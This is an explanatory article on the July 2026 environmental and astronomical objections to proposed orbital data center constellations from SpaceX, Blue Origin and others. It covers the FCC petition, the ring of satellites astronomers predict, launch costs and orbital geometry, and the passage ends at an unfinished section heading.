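# The environmental case against orbital data centers: the July 2026 warnings about SpaceX, Blue Origin, the atmosphere and the night sky

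## What did the experts warn of in July 2026?

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, that carries computer chips and processes data in orbit on solar power. In November 2025 Starcloud, a US startup, launched one about the size of a small fridge with an advanced Nvidia chip aboard, as O'Callaghan reported in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (2026). On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, to launch up to one million data center satellites. The FCC invited comments in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). By May Starcloud, Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin and the startup Cowboy Space had applied too.

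The SpaceX application alone drew well over a thousand public comments, including objections from astronomers and doubts from NASA. On 8 July, three campaign groups asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had studied their effects on the air, the sky and the orbits around Earth. Their main complaint was that nobody had studied the plans. Later that month, the news site Space.com carried a warning from a space engineer and two astronomers that orbital data centers and orbiting mirrors would together create a bright ring across the night sky.

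### Why put computers in orbit?

Data centers on the ground need land, a grid connection and usually cooling water. They used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, according to O'Callaghan. In the United States they will account for nearly half of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030, according to Scientific American, and local officials have become reluctant to approve new ones. Some technology executives now talk of orbit as a way to avoid fights over permits.

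A satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight uninterrupted by clouds or night, and it needs no local grid or fresh water. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, cites solar energy and water savings as his reasons for putting data centers in orbit. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* also gives water and electricity as the two reasons. The companies' case is therefore partly environmental, and both sides in the July dispute claimed to be protecting the planet.

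A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it has to radiate the heat into space, which O'Callaghan counts among the problems engineers still face. Launches would also have to become much cheaper before computing in orbit could pay. On 17 July Peter Howson, a geographer at Northumbria University, challenged the environmental argument itself in *Why AI's environmental footprint won't disappear into orbit* (Howson, 2026). He called for counting the environmental impact of the whole life cycle, including the water and rocket fuel that launches consume.

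### Orbits and magnitudes

All the proposed satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A constellation is a fleet of satellites that its owner runs as one system. The United States began launching one, the GPS navigation satellites, in the late 1970s. GPS needs only about 30 satellites, whereas SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 for its internet service, Starlink.

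Most of the argument in July concerned the dawn-dusk orbit. It passes close to both poles and follows the terminator (the line between day and night) all year, so a satellite in it is in sunlight most of the time.

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with smaller numbers for brighter objects. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. The full Moon is about magnitude −12.7, Venus at its brightest is about −4.5, and the faintest stars visible to the naked eye from a dark place are about 6. Venus is therefore about 16,000 times as bright as the faintest visible star, and the full Moon is about 1,900 times as bright as Venus. The International Astronomical Union, the world body of professional astronomers, wants satellites kept at magnitude 7 or fainter, just too faint to see with the naked eye.

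### The petition of 8 July

DarkSky International campaigns against light pollution. Its partners were Environment America, a network of state environmental groups, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which supports government staff who work on the environment. In their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), the groups ask the FCC to conduct a single study of all the applications and to pause licensing until it is finished. They do not ask for a permanent ban. They want the agency to examine several alternatives, including starting with far fewer satellites, from a handful to hundreds.

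Earthjustice, a nonprofit environmental law organization, filed the petition for them, and one of its attorneys, Jan Hasselman, said the groups would sue if they had to. In the same press release, Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, PEER's director, Tim Whitehouse, called it reckless to allow a million satellites without an environmental review. A day later, Space.com used his word in the headline of its first report, Gohd's *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism* (2026).

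The petition is a lawyers' document and argues one side. Its claims also differ a good deal in how much stands behind them.

For the night sky, the petitioners rely on the American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main body of professional astronomers in the United States. The society ran preliminary simulations of a fleet of about a million satellites. In these simulations, tens of thousands of satellites were easily visible to the naked eye around the world, and visible satellites far outnumbered stars over much of the globe, for much of the night and much of the year. The petitioners also compare more than a million moving points of light with the roughly 5,000 stars visible to the naked eye. That comparison overstates the problem, because the Earth hides most of the fleet from any one observer and not every satellite would be bright enough to notice. The society's count is more reliable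 and still serious.

The claim about air pollution starts from how quickly satellites wear out. If each lasts five years, a fleet of a million would lose and replace up to 200,000 a year. Rockets release soot and alumina (aluminum oxide) at every height as they climb, and old satellites leave more alumina and other metals when they burn up on reentry. Alumina reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs it, which warms the stratosphere (roughly 10 to 50 km up) and cools the ground beneath. The petitioners write that nearly all of these pollutants also destroy ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

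They call this pollution "potentially catastrophic", but their petition doesn't estimate how much ozone a million-satellite fleet would destroy or how far it would shift temperatures. They want the FCC to find out. They also worry that metal from burning satellites might disturb the Earth's magnetic field, though they describe this as speculative. The figure of 200,000 re-entries a year is an upper limit, because SpaceX plans to push some old satellites above 2,000 km instead of burning them. NASA could not tell from the application how many.

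The petitioners explain how satellite collisions could multiply but don't give a probability. When two satellites collide, the fragments can strike other satellites, and in a crowded enough orbit the collisions would become self-sustaining. Scientists have discussed this possibility, called the Kessler syndrome, since the 1970s. In the worst case, it would close parts of space to satellites and crews. By the petitioners' estimate, the new fleets would multiply the number of satellites about seventy-fold, and more debris would survive re-entry and reach the ground. The petition also cites NASA, which told the FCC that Starcloud had not supplied enough information to calculate the risk of collision and that Blue Origin's application lacked a plan for limiting debris.

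Throughout the document, the petitioners object that the FCC was about to decide without an environmental review. Its rules, last overhauled in 1986, exempt licenses from such reviews by default, and the companies had not provided the missing analysis. The petitioners found two sentences from Cowboy Space, three from Blue Origin and a single reference from SpaceX on how the companies would limit their satellites' brightness. When critics objected, SpaceX and Blue Origin promised to work on dimming but again gave no technical detail. The claim about missing detail is the easiest of the July claims to check, because it concerns what the companies wrote rather than the predicted effects of a million satellites.

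### The ring

On 10 July, two days after the petition, the FCC licensed a test satellite for Reflect Orbital, a California company that hopes to put 50,000 mirrors in orbit to light solar farms after dusk. The mirrors would do no computing, but the warning that Pultarova reported in *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky* (2026) also covered them because they would use the same dawn-dusk orbit as the data centers.

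Hugh Lewis, professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, warned that orbital data centers and mirrors would have an "absolutely catastrophic" effect on the night sky. Both need unbroken sunlight, which Lewis said restricts them to the orbit above the terminator, the line between day and night. Starlink's satellites are spread around the whole planet, but the new ones would have to be stacked in layers above that line. From the ground, they would look like a dense band, all moving in the same direction.

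Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina in Canada, had worked with colleagues on computer models of several of the fleets, including those of SpaceX, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space. In the resulting pictures, the satellites outnumber and outshine the visible stars. The ring of satellites would cross the sky twice a day, between about six and eight in the evening and again just before dawn, so it would spoil more of the darkness in winter than in summer. Even after it had set, its scattered light would brighten the sky for up to two hours. Lawler said telescopes would get less science out of each paid hour, and the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth would also suffer. She cautioned that the models use public data, that the real satellites may differ, and that the work had not been peer reviewed.

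John Barentine, an astronomer who campaigns for dark skies, said that satellites and debris already circle the Earth in rings that people mostly cannot see. Mirrors, he said, would turn these rings into bright tracks during the twilight hours astronomers most need. His warning is about Reflect Orbital, not data centers. Lawler's bluntest remark, that mirrors in orbit would mean the end of astronomy, is also about Reflect Orbital. An earlier study by the European Southern Observatory, which Pultarova also cites, found that 50,000 mirrors would brighten the night sky by up to 300 percent.

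The difference between mirrors and data center satellites matters most for the article's boldest claim, that the ring would outshine the full Moon. Pultarova writes that each mirror would be at least as bright as Venus. About 1,900 lights that bright equal one full Moon, so the mirrors could match it with only a small part of their fleet above the horizon. A million data center satellites could match it alone only if each shone at magnitude 2.3, nearly as bright as the Pole Star, and all were above the same horizon at once, which cannot happen. The claim about the Moon therefore depends on the mirrors, but the forecast of more satellites than stars is about the data centers and doesn't require mirrors.

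As of July, the FCC had licensed one Reflect Orbital mirror, for a test, and the other 49,999 were a plan for 2035, while the data center companies had filed for their full fleets. The petitioners still asked the FCC to include the mirrors in the same study, and to consider Reflect Orbital's whole plan rather than just the first satellite.

The license for that one mirror was also a new example of the missing review that critics had complained about. The FCC held that its rules do not cover harm to optical astronomy and declined to consider it. Lawler asked who was responsible for the problem if the only agency that licenses American satellites said it was not. The AAS also wanted the commission to consider every effect of the mirror, because no other agency could.

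The word "catastrophic" came up often in July 2026, and people used it for at least three things. Lewis meant the look of the night sky, including the effect of mirrors. The petitioners meant air pollution from rockets and burning satellites. The AAS had warned that Reflect Orbital's satellite could cause "catastrophic interference" with federally funded research, according to policy news from the American Institute of Physics, which counts the society among its members. Newspapers were less precise. On 24 July an Indian daily covered the petition under the headline *Even Outer Space Won't Be Safe From Data Centre Pollution, Experts Warn* (2026), although the petitioners were campaign groups drawing on experts' work, and they most feared pollution of the Earth's own air.

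On 25 November the FCC conditionally approved SpaceX's system and put off a decision on part of the application, as EconoTimes reported in *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

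## What do the companies plan to launch?

By the end of July 2026, at least five US companies had applied to the FCC to launch a total of about 1.26 million satellites as orbital data centers. SpaceX accounted for four-fifths of them. For comparison, just over 15,000 satellites of every kind were active in May, according to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), a survey for the nonprofit Secure World Foundation.

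The applications contain little engineering detail. Starcloud gave few specifics such as size and mass, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*, and the FCC's notices on the other four fleets don't include the power of a single satellite. Later filings added some of the missing details. Boley, Lawler and Rein's *Rings in the Sky* (2026), a paper on the effects on the sky, collects the areas shown in the table below. Space.com had shown Samantha Lawler's models in July.

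The power column is a rough estimate. It assumes that solar cells cover each satellite's whole area and turn a quarter of the sunlight, which is about 1,360 watts per square meter above the atmosphere, into electricity. The radiator and body take up part of that area, so the true figures are probably lower.

| Constellation | Satellites | Altitude (km) | Orbit | Area of one satellite (m²) | Estimated power (kW) | First launch |
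|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Starmind | up to 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 | about half dawn-dusk, half tilted about 30° | 800, possibly 1,500 | 270–510 | 2027 or later |
| Orbital Compute | up to 100,000 | 500–850 | sun-synchronous | – | – | – |
| Starcloud | up to 88,000 | 600–850 | dawn-dusk | 1,320 | 450 | test satellite in November 2025; fleet 2027 or later |
| Blue Origin Project Sunrise | up to 51,600 | 500–1,800 | sun-synchronous | – | – | 2027 or later |
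| Cowboy Space Stampede | 20,000 | 700–1,000 | dawn-dusk | 3,870 | 1,300 | from 2028 |

### SpaceX's two halves

SpaceX's January application gave only a broad range of altitudes, in orbital shells (groups of satellites at nearly the same altitude and tilt) up to 50 km thick. The company told the FCC that it would fly different versions of its hardware in different shells. On 16 March, it set out a more definite layout in its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which listed 998,240 satellites in four groups as an example of how the fleet might look.

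Two of the groups, with a total of 498,740 satellites, would fly in sun-synchronous orbits at about 707 to 744 km and 967 to 1,002 km. Each of their 44 shells would hold a single ring of more than 11,000 satellites. If evenly spaced, the satellites in a ring would be about 4 km apart.

The other two groups, with 499,500 satellites, would fly slightly lower, in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator. They would stay within about 30 degrees of latitude north or south, roughly as far from the equator as Cairo or New Orleans, and would spend part of most orbits in the Earth's shadow. SpaceX would spread them over 30 differently oriented orbits per shell, forming a broad belt around the planet. Hugh Lewis's description of a dense band stacked above the terminator therefore fits only about half of SpaceX's fleet.

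SpaceX has since updated the layout. According to Boley and colleagues, the update gives a total of one million satellites, but the rows of its table add up to 1,198,120. The update also includes altitudes down to about 550 km and still splits the satellites almost exactly evenly between the two kinds of orbit. When the FCC approved the system in November, it allowed six combinations of altitude and tilt, as Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The cap is one million satellites, so SpaceX can't fill every row of its table.

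The satellites would pass data to one another and to Starlink by laser, and Starlink would carry it to the ground. SpaceX wants radio only as a backup for controlling and repairing the satellites. The other applicants plan much the same, which puts them in an odd position because the agency they are applying to mainly allocates radio frequencies.

### The other fleets

Starcloud wants to train and run AI models on its satellites and to sell other cloud computing. In its application, the company argued that it could build data centers in space at sizes and power levels impossible on Earth. The FCC accepted the application on 13 March, and the company's investors include the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026).

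Blue Origin followed within days. It wants 300 to 1,000 satellites in each orbital plane, according to the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* of 17 April 2026. Boley and colleagues infer from the sample orbits in the application that the planes would alternate between two slightly different tilts relative to the terminator, forming two crossing rings. Blue Origin says the fleet would complement data centers on the ground, but the fleet would rely on TeraWave, a communications constellation the company has yet to build. Forrester (2026), in *Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites*, quotes a critic who said the project needed "a network that doesn't exist, a rocket that's hardly flown, and FCC approval".

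Cowboy Space, a California startup formerly called Aetherflux, is developing its own rocket, whose upper stage would stay in orbit and serve as the computing platform, according to *Cowboy Space proposes 20,000 satellite orbital data center constellation* (2026), a report by the news site spacetoday.net. Upper stages normally become waste once they have delivered their cargo. The design is unfinished, and the company will need a change to its license before it can offer a service, according to ISS Tracker's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*. Cowboy Space told the FCC that it could start commercial work with a single satellite (Forrester, 2026, *Cowboy Space wants 20,000 satellites for Stampede*). The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* of 12 June 2026 shows that the whole fleet would use dawn-dusk orbits.

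The fifth applicant, Orbital Compute, filed on 24 June for a fleet larger than Starcloud's. It has had far less attention, perhaps because the FCC did not list the application in *Applications Accepted for Filing* until 31 July 2026, after that month's warnings.

Google's Project Suncatcher is much smaller. Google and the satellite company Planet plan to put Google's AI chips in a dawn-dusk orbit at about 650 km. The published design has 81 satellites, although Shi and Christensen note that the actual plans may differ.

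The Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab plan the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a fleet of 2,800 satellites at 500 to 1,000 km. Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology plans 16 satellites in dawn-dusk orbits. The National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia regards Three-Body as part of a wider Chinese military and intelligence strategy. The institute's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) argues that cost is therefore not the only question for the United States. The Chinese and Google fleets total fewer than 3,000 satellites, so the American filings matter most for the night sky and the atmosphere.

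### The mirrors

Reflect Orbital wants to sell sunlight, not computing. It would turn thin mirrors in orbit to reflect sunlight onto a chosen place after dusk or before dawn. The dawn-dusk orbit suits this because a satellite there is in full sunlight while the ground on one side of its path is dark.

The Sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so light from a flat mirror spreads by the same angle on its way down. From 600 km up, it would cover a patch of ground at least 5 or 6 km across, however small the mirror. The company wants 50,000 mirrors because one tens of meters wide would spread its light so thinly over that patch that a solar farm would need many aimed at it at once, and because each would pass out of range within minutes and another would have to take its place.

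Any light people see from a data center satellite is a side effect of its design, and its builder can try to reduce it. Reflect Orbital's product is reflected sunlight, so the company can keep its beam away from an observatory but can't dim the mirrors without giving up what it plans to sell.

### How big is one satellite?

The published sizes for a SpaceX satellite look contradictory, mostly because some are lengths and others are areas. In February the astronomer Jonathan McDowell guessed that one would be about 100 meters from tip to tip. By late March the magazine Sky & Telescope had added that details from Musk suggested 170 meters. After the FCC approved the fleet in November, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gave 70 to 75 meters.

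The satellites have not necessarily shrunk. Their area is more useful than their length for judging brightness. After the FCC asked for more information, SpaceX gave a cross-sectional area of about 800 square meters, including the body, radiators and solar panels. The most recent figure, from a further filing, is a possible 1,500 square meters, according to Boley and colleagues. A satellite 72 meters long would average 11 meters wide at the smaller area and 21 meters wide at the larger, so it could catch nearly twice as much sunlight without being any longer.

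A Starlink V2 Mini, a model SpaceX has launched in the thousands since 2023, has roughly 100 square meters of solar panels and spans about 30 meters. A Starmind satellite would have about eight times the area, or about fifteen times at the upper figure. The International Space Station is 109 meters long and has 2,250 square meters of solar panels. SpaceX's satellites would be smaller than the station, but Cowboy Space's would have a larger area than the station's panels. An early sketch from Cowboy Space implied an even larger satellite, with about 4,800 square meters of solar panels and radiators of similar size.

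A million satellites of 800 square meters each would have a combined area of 800 square kilometers, about the land area of New York City. At 1,500 square meters each, their combined area would be nearly that of Greater London.

### How much of this will fly?

Satellite companies often file for more satellites than they launch, as Caleb Henry of the research firm Quilty Space noted about these fleets in *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (Axios, 2026). The astronomers agree that this is common, but Boley and colleagues still model each fleet at its full filed size because the numbers are so extreme.

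The FCC normally discourages companies from applying for satellites they may never launch by setting launch deadlines and requiring a bond, which companies can lose if they don't launch as promised. SpaceX, Blue Origin, Cowboy Space and Orbital Compute all asked to be exempt from both rules. Without those rules, applying for too many satellites costs a company very little. SpaceX's license does set deadlines, which run to 2040.

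Amazon, whose own internet satellites compete with Starlink, called SpaceX's application speculative and unlikely to lead to a real fleet. SpaceX replied that it already operates the largest constellation in history. That is a fair point, but Starlink is also still far smaller than planned. In 2020 SpaceX applied for nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlinks. By January 2026 the FCC had authorized 15,000 and deferred a decision on the other 14,988, according to SatNews (2026). SpaceX plans 42,000 Starlinks of all kinds and has launched more than 10,000.

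SpaceX promises to start with far fewer data center satellites than the maximum of one million, so that it can measure their effect on the atmosphere before adding more. Warnings that assume all one million describe the worst case the license allows. Even a tenth of that number would be more than six times as many satellites as are working today.

Investors have put modest sums into the startups. Starcloud raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, and Cowboy Space raised $275 million. Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology reportedly has access to $8.4 billion in credit, a large amount for a plan to launch 16 satellites. SpaceX made orbital data centers a key part of its pitch to investors when it filed to go public.

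In the same filing SpaceX warned of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies". It also warned that the business might never become viable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But Shi and Christensen point out that it is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the FCC applications.

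SpaceX would have to launch about 23 satellites every hour just to keep a million in orbit, at the petitioners' rate of 200,000 replacements a year. Musk has talked of a launch every hour carrying 200 tons, which would allow nearly nine tons per satellite. In early 2026, SpaceX launched a rocket every few days. McDowell called the industrial scale "staggering", wondered whether the plan was a publicity stunt, and did not expect it to happen in the next few years.

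The plans depend on Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX is developing. Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the effects of advanced AI, published the most detailed public cost study, *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), in May. The study put the price of reaching orbit at roughly $1,500 per kilogram then, and estimates that Starship would cost about $475 if SpaceX threw each one away, $228 if it reused only the lower stage ten times, and $93 if it reused both stages ten times.

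By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had flown two of the lower stages a second time. It had not yet caught or reflown an upper stage, which has to survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C without needing expensive repairs. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket carries 45 tonnes, less than a third of what Starship should carry, and the company has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. Blue Origin therefore has less reason than SpaceX to expect that it can launch its own fleet cheaply.

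Forethought thinks people overrate the problem of cooling orbital data centers. Cowboy Space hopes to use the cold of space, but its satellites, like all the others, can shed heat only by radiating it. A panel at 60°C radiates roughly 650 watts per square meter from each face. A satellite using 270 kW would need about 200 square meters of two-sided panel, plus more to offset the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth.

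That is large but buildable, and weight is the harder problem. The space station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought estimates that engineers could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram with carbon fiber panels and special coatings, and that cooling would then make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost. Prototype panels have shown the necessary material properties, but nobody has flown such radiators at the size a data center needs. Shi and Christensen, writing the same month, still listed heat among the main open questions.

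Technicians can replace failed chips on the ground but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators that served those chips would go to waste. Forethought assumes that a fleet would lose 9 percent of its computing power a year this way, so its owner would have to launch about 40 percent more supporting hardware over five years. The actual failure rate could be higher or lower. Links between satellites are also slower than the cables inside a data center, which would probably limit early fleets to running AI models. Training large models, as Starcloud intends to do, requires chips to exchange far more data.

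Forethought estimated the total cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. A data center on the US grid would cost $37.6 billion. An orbital one would cost $48.2 billion with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Chips account for $25.6 billion in every case, which limits what any company can save by moving to orbit. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers make the hardware lighter, by more than half in the cheapest case. An orbital data center would save about a fifth if Starship works as well as SpaceX's current rockets and the engineers succeed, but it would cost much more than one on the ground if launch prices stay near today's.

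Assuming AI doesn't transform the economy first, Forethought expects orbital data centers to supply little of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks they could plausibly house much of the new capacity built later in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX makes 1,095 Starship launches in 2031 and puts about 4 gigawatts of data center capacity into orbit. At 270 kW per satellite, that is about 15,000 satellites, which would double the number of active satellites in orbit and amount to 1.5 percent of the planned million.

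The projects launched so far are much smaller. Starcloud's one satellite trained a small language model and ran Google's Gemma model. The Three-Body project had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Network World's *Space data-center news* (2026), the largest computing cluster in orbit in April belonged to Kepler Communications, a Canadian company that isn't among the FCC applicants. These satellites have shown that AI chips can work in orbit, but not whether a large fleet would be profitable.

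At the start of December 2026, SpaceX was still the only one of the five applicants with permission to build its fleet. It had received that permission less than two weeks earlier.

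## Why would the satellites form a ring, and who would see it?

A satellite's orbit lies in a plane through the center of the Earth. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, that plane would keep the same orientation relative to the stars as the Earth moved around the Sun. An orbit that faced the Sun squarely in March would be edge-on to it by June, and its satellites would then spend about a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow.

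The Earth bulges at the equator, where the surface is about 21 km further from the center than at the poles. Whenever a satellite is north or south of the equator, the bulge pulls it slightly back toward the equator. This pull makes the plane of the orbit swivel slowly around the Earth's axis rather than tip toward the equator, much as a leaning top circles instead of falling over. Engineers call this swivel precession.

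An orbit tilted less than 90 degrees to the equator swivels westward, and one tilted more than 90 degrees swivels eastward. Seen from the Earth, the Sun moves eastward against the stars by just under one degree a day. An orbit that swivels eastward at that rate keeps the same face to the Sun all year, which makes it sun-synchronous. Boley and colleagues give the tilt that a circular orbit needs:

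i ≈ arccos[ −(2ωₚ / 3J₂nₛ) × (a / Rₑ)² ]

Here i is the tilt and ωₚ is the rate at which the plane has to turn, one full turn a year. J₂, about 0.00108, measures how much the Earth bulges. The satellite's angular speed along its orbit is nₛ, its distance from the center of the Earth is a, and Rₑ is the Earth's radius at the equator. The formula gives a tilt of 98.2 degrees at 700 km. At 1,400 km the tilt has to be larger, 101.4 degrees, because the bulge has less effect there.

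In a letter to the FCC on 29 May, SpaceX listed tilts of 97.7 degrees for its rings at 565 to 585 km and 99.4 degrees for those at 967 to 1,002 km, both of which match the formula. For the rings at 707 to 744 km it listed 97.2 degrees, about one degree too low. That difference would make the orbital planes fall behind the Sun by about 47 degrees a year and soon leave the terminator, so the figure is probably a typing error. Boley and colleagues used tilts from the formula instead of those in the filings.

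### One plane or two

The tilt determines how fast the orbital plane turns but not which way it faces. Many sun-synchronous satellites cross the equator in mid-morning, local time, and pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. To stay in sunlight, a satellite has to cross within about an hour of 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so that its orbital plane faces the Sun. It can then keep one side in permanent shade, which may help with cooling.

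Every company that wants constant sunlight therefore needs nearly the same orbital plane. It can choose an altitude but little else, so the satellites end up in rings stacked one above another. Starlink, by contrast, has to serve customers at all hours, so SpaceX spreads its orbital planes around the whole globe.

Each altitude has two dawn-dusk planes, because a satellite can cross the equator going north at 6 p.m. and south at 6 a.m., or the other way round. Because the tilt is about 98 degrees rather than 90, the planes lean about 8 degrees to opposite sides of the poles. They cross above the equator and are about 16 degrees apart near the poles, so from the side they look like a narrow X.

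Blue Origin's two crossing rings would form such an X-ring, and Boley and colleagues infer the same shape for SpaceX. In March, SpaceX named limiting the number of planes per shell as one way to protect astronomy. In its May letter, it split each of its single rings into two, with the satellites about 8 km apart. Cowboy Space's filing points to a single ring that would cross the equator 48 minutes later than the others. The company hasn't explained the timing.

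Satellites in one arm of an X-ring would head north while those in the other headed south. Hugh Lewis's description of satellites all moving the same way applies to Cowboy Space's single ring but not to the two larger fleets.

### Eclipse seasons

The trade publication Converge Digest reported, citing SpaceX's January filing, that satellites in sun-synchronous orbits should be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time. That is hard to achieve at the altitudes SpaceX has chosen, because the Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4 degrees. In December the north pole leans away from the Sun, and the northern end of the ring leans with it toward the night side. If the ring's own tilt is in the same direction, the two angles add.

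At 1,400 km, a ring tilted at 101.4 degrees reaches 101.4 + 23.4 − 90 = 34.8 degrees behind the terminator. The Earth's shadow is roughly a cylinder as wide as the Earth. A satellite at that angle clears the shadow only if its distance from the Earth's center is at least the Earth's radius (6,378 km) divided by the cosine of 34.8 degrees. That is about 7,770 km, or roughly 1,400 km above the ground.

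Every lower dawn-dusk orbit has an eclipse season, some weeks around one solstice when its satellites pass through Earth's shadow on every circuit. Only the upper part of Blue Origin's fleet would fly high enough to avoid it. SpaceX's approved orbits, which reach only 1,002 km according to Szondy, are too low.

The same geometry gives a rough idea of how much sunlight the satellites would lose. A SpaceX satellite at 985 km would have an eclipse season of about eight weeks a year, with at most 13 minutes of shadow per orbit. At 575 km, the season would last nearly 14 weeks, with up to 21 minutes of shadow per orbit. Over a year, the satellites would be in sunlight about 98 percent of the time at the higher altitude and 95 percent at the lower one. SpaceX plans to fill its shells below 600 km first, so its earliest satellites would have the longest eclipse seasons.

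That is a modest loss of energy, and Boley and colleagues worry more about the interruptions. During the season, a satellite would go in and out of shadow about every 90 minutes. It would have to carry batteries or pause heavy computing, and cope with large temperature swings.

Earth's shadow would also leave visible gaps in the ring. The northern part of one of SpaceX's two rings would be dark in December, and the southern part of the other would be dark in June. The northern part of Cowboy Space's ring would also be dark in December, but the whole ring would be lit in June.

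### From the equator to the Arctic

The rings stay above the terminator while the Earth turns beneath them, so most people would pass under them twice a day, at around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. These are solar times, which can differ from clock time by an hour or more, especially in summer. The evening ring rises in the east during the afternoon, is highest at about 6 and then sinks in the west.

Marcy's *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that sun-synchronous satellites would be above the horizon for at least six hours a day, three around sunset and three around sunrise. Marcy assumed data centers kilometers across, far larger than any in the filings, but the timing depends on altitude, not size. About half of those hours are in daylight, when nobody would notice the ring. How well an observer could see it depends on how dark the sky is at 6 o'clock, which varies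 with latitude and season.

The table uses the same geometry for SpaceX's rings, with all their orbital planes lined up. Heights are in degrees above the horizon, where 90 is straight overhead.

| Latitude | Midwinter, 6 p.m. | Midwinter, 7 p.m. | Midwinter, midnight | Midsummer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator | Sunset; X overhead | Almost dark; rings 10–20° up in the west | None lit | Same as in winter |
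| 30° | Deep twilight; a band on each side of overhead | Dark; bands 10–40° up in the west | None lit | Highest in daylight; low in the west by dark |
| 50° | Dark; bands about 40° up in the east and west | Dark; one band still high, the other low in the west | Just below the horizon | Highest in daylight; at most 5° up by dark, at about 10 p.m. |
| 68° | Dark; one band lit, the other partly in shadow | Much the same | Almost all in shadow or below the horizon | No night |

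Samantha Lawler told Space.com that people on the equator would see the X rise, while people further north would see two separate bands. On the equator, the Sun sets at about 6 p.m. all year. The X would be overhead at sunset, when the sky is still bright, and well down in the west an hour later.

At a latitude of 30 degrees, the rings would be a worse problem in winter. La Serena, Chile, is at about 30 degrees south, near several of the world's large observatories. At 6 p.m. there in June and July, only the last stage of twilight remains, and the rings would be close to their highest. In December and January, the Sun is still up at that hour.

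At 50 degrees, roughly the latitude of London, Prague and Vancouver, the seasons differ more. In midwinter the sky is fully dark by 6 p.m., so people would see both bands high up on their way home from work. In midsummer the sky isn't properly dark until about 10 p.m., and by then SpaceX's rings would have sunk almost to the horizon. Cowboy Space's ring would be highest closer to 7 p.m., when the winter sky is already fully dark.

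At 68 degrees north, about the latitude of Inuvik in northern Canada, the Sun doesn't rise at the December solstice, and some part of a ring over the poles is always above the horizon. The sky is reasonably dark for about 19 hours that day. Boley and colleagues write that people could see satellites for 24 hours a day, which slightly overstates it, because around noon the Sun is less than two degrees below the horizon and the sky is bright.

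At that latitude, Blue Origin's highest satellites would still be in sunlight at midnight on the solstice. SpaceX's rings would be easier to see at midnight nearer the equinoxes, when Earth's shadow no longer covers part of them. Antarctic research stations, many of them even closer to the pole, would have a similar view in June.

### An arc or a scatter

Boley and colleagues simulated two versions of each fleet, using two programs they had written independently, and the results agreed. In the "tight" version, all the orbital planes of a ring line up exactly. In the "relaxed" version, they are scattered at random by up to 10 degrees to either side, a range based on the tolerances in the companies' filings.

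Shifting an orbital plane by 10 degrees moves it much more than 10 degrees across the sky, because the satellites are close to the ground compared with the size of the Earth. For someone on the equator at 6 p.m., a plane at 700 km that is 10 degrees out of line passes only about 26 degrees above the horizon instead of overhead. The relaxed planes would therefore scatter satellites across most of the sky from west to east instead of forming an arc, with about as many in view as in the tight case.

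The companies haven't said which they intend. Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever* points out that a looser spread would reduce the risk of collisions, which gives the companies a reason to choose it. But SpaceX's March filing suggests a tighter arrangement. The company said it was considering orbital tilts that would make the planes of different shells swivel at the same rate, so that their spacing stays the same for years.

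Some satellites would be outside even a tight ring. Based on Starlink's record, Boley and colleagues assume that satellites last five years and take two months to climb to their orbits and two months to come down, so about 7 percent would be in transit at any time. Several companies could also fill the sky together, each with a ring at a slightly different angle. The researchers couldn't name a least harmful layout, because a single ring covers less of the sky than an X but packs its satellites more densely.

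### The 30-degree shells

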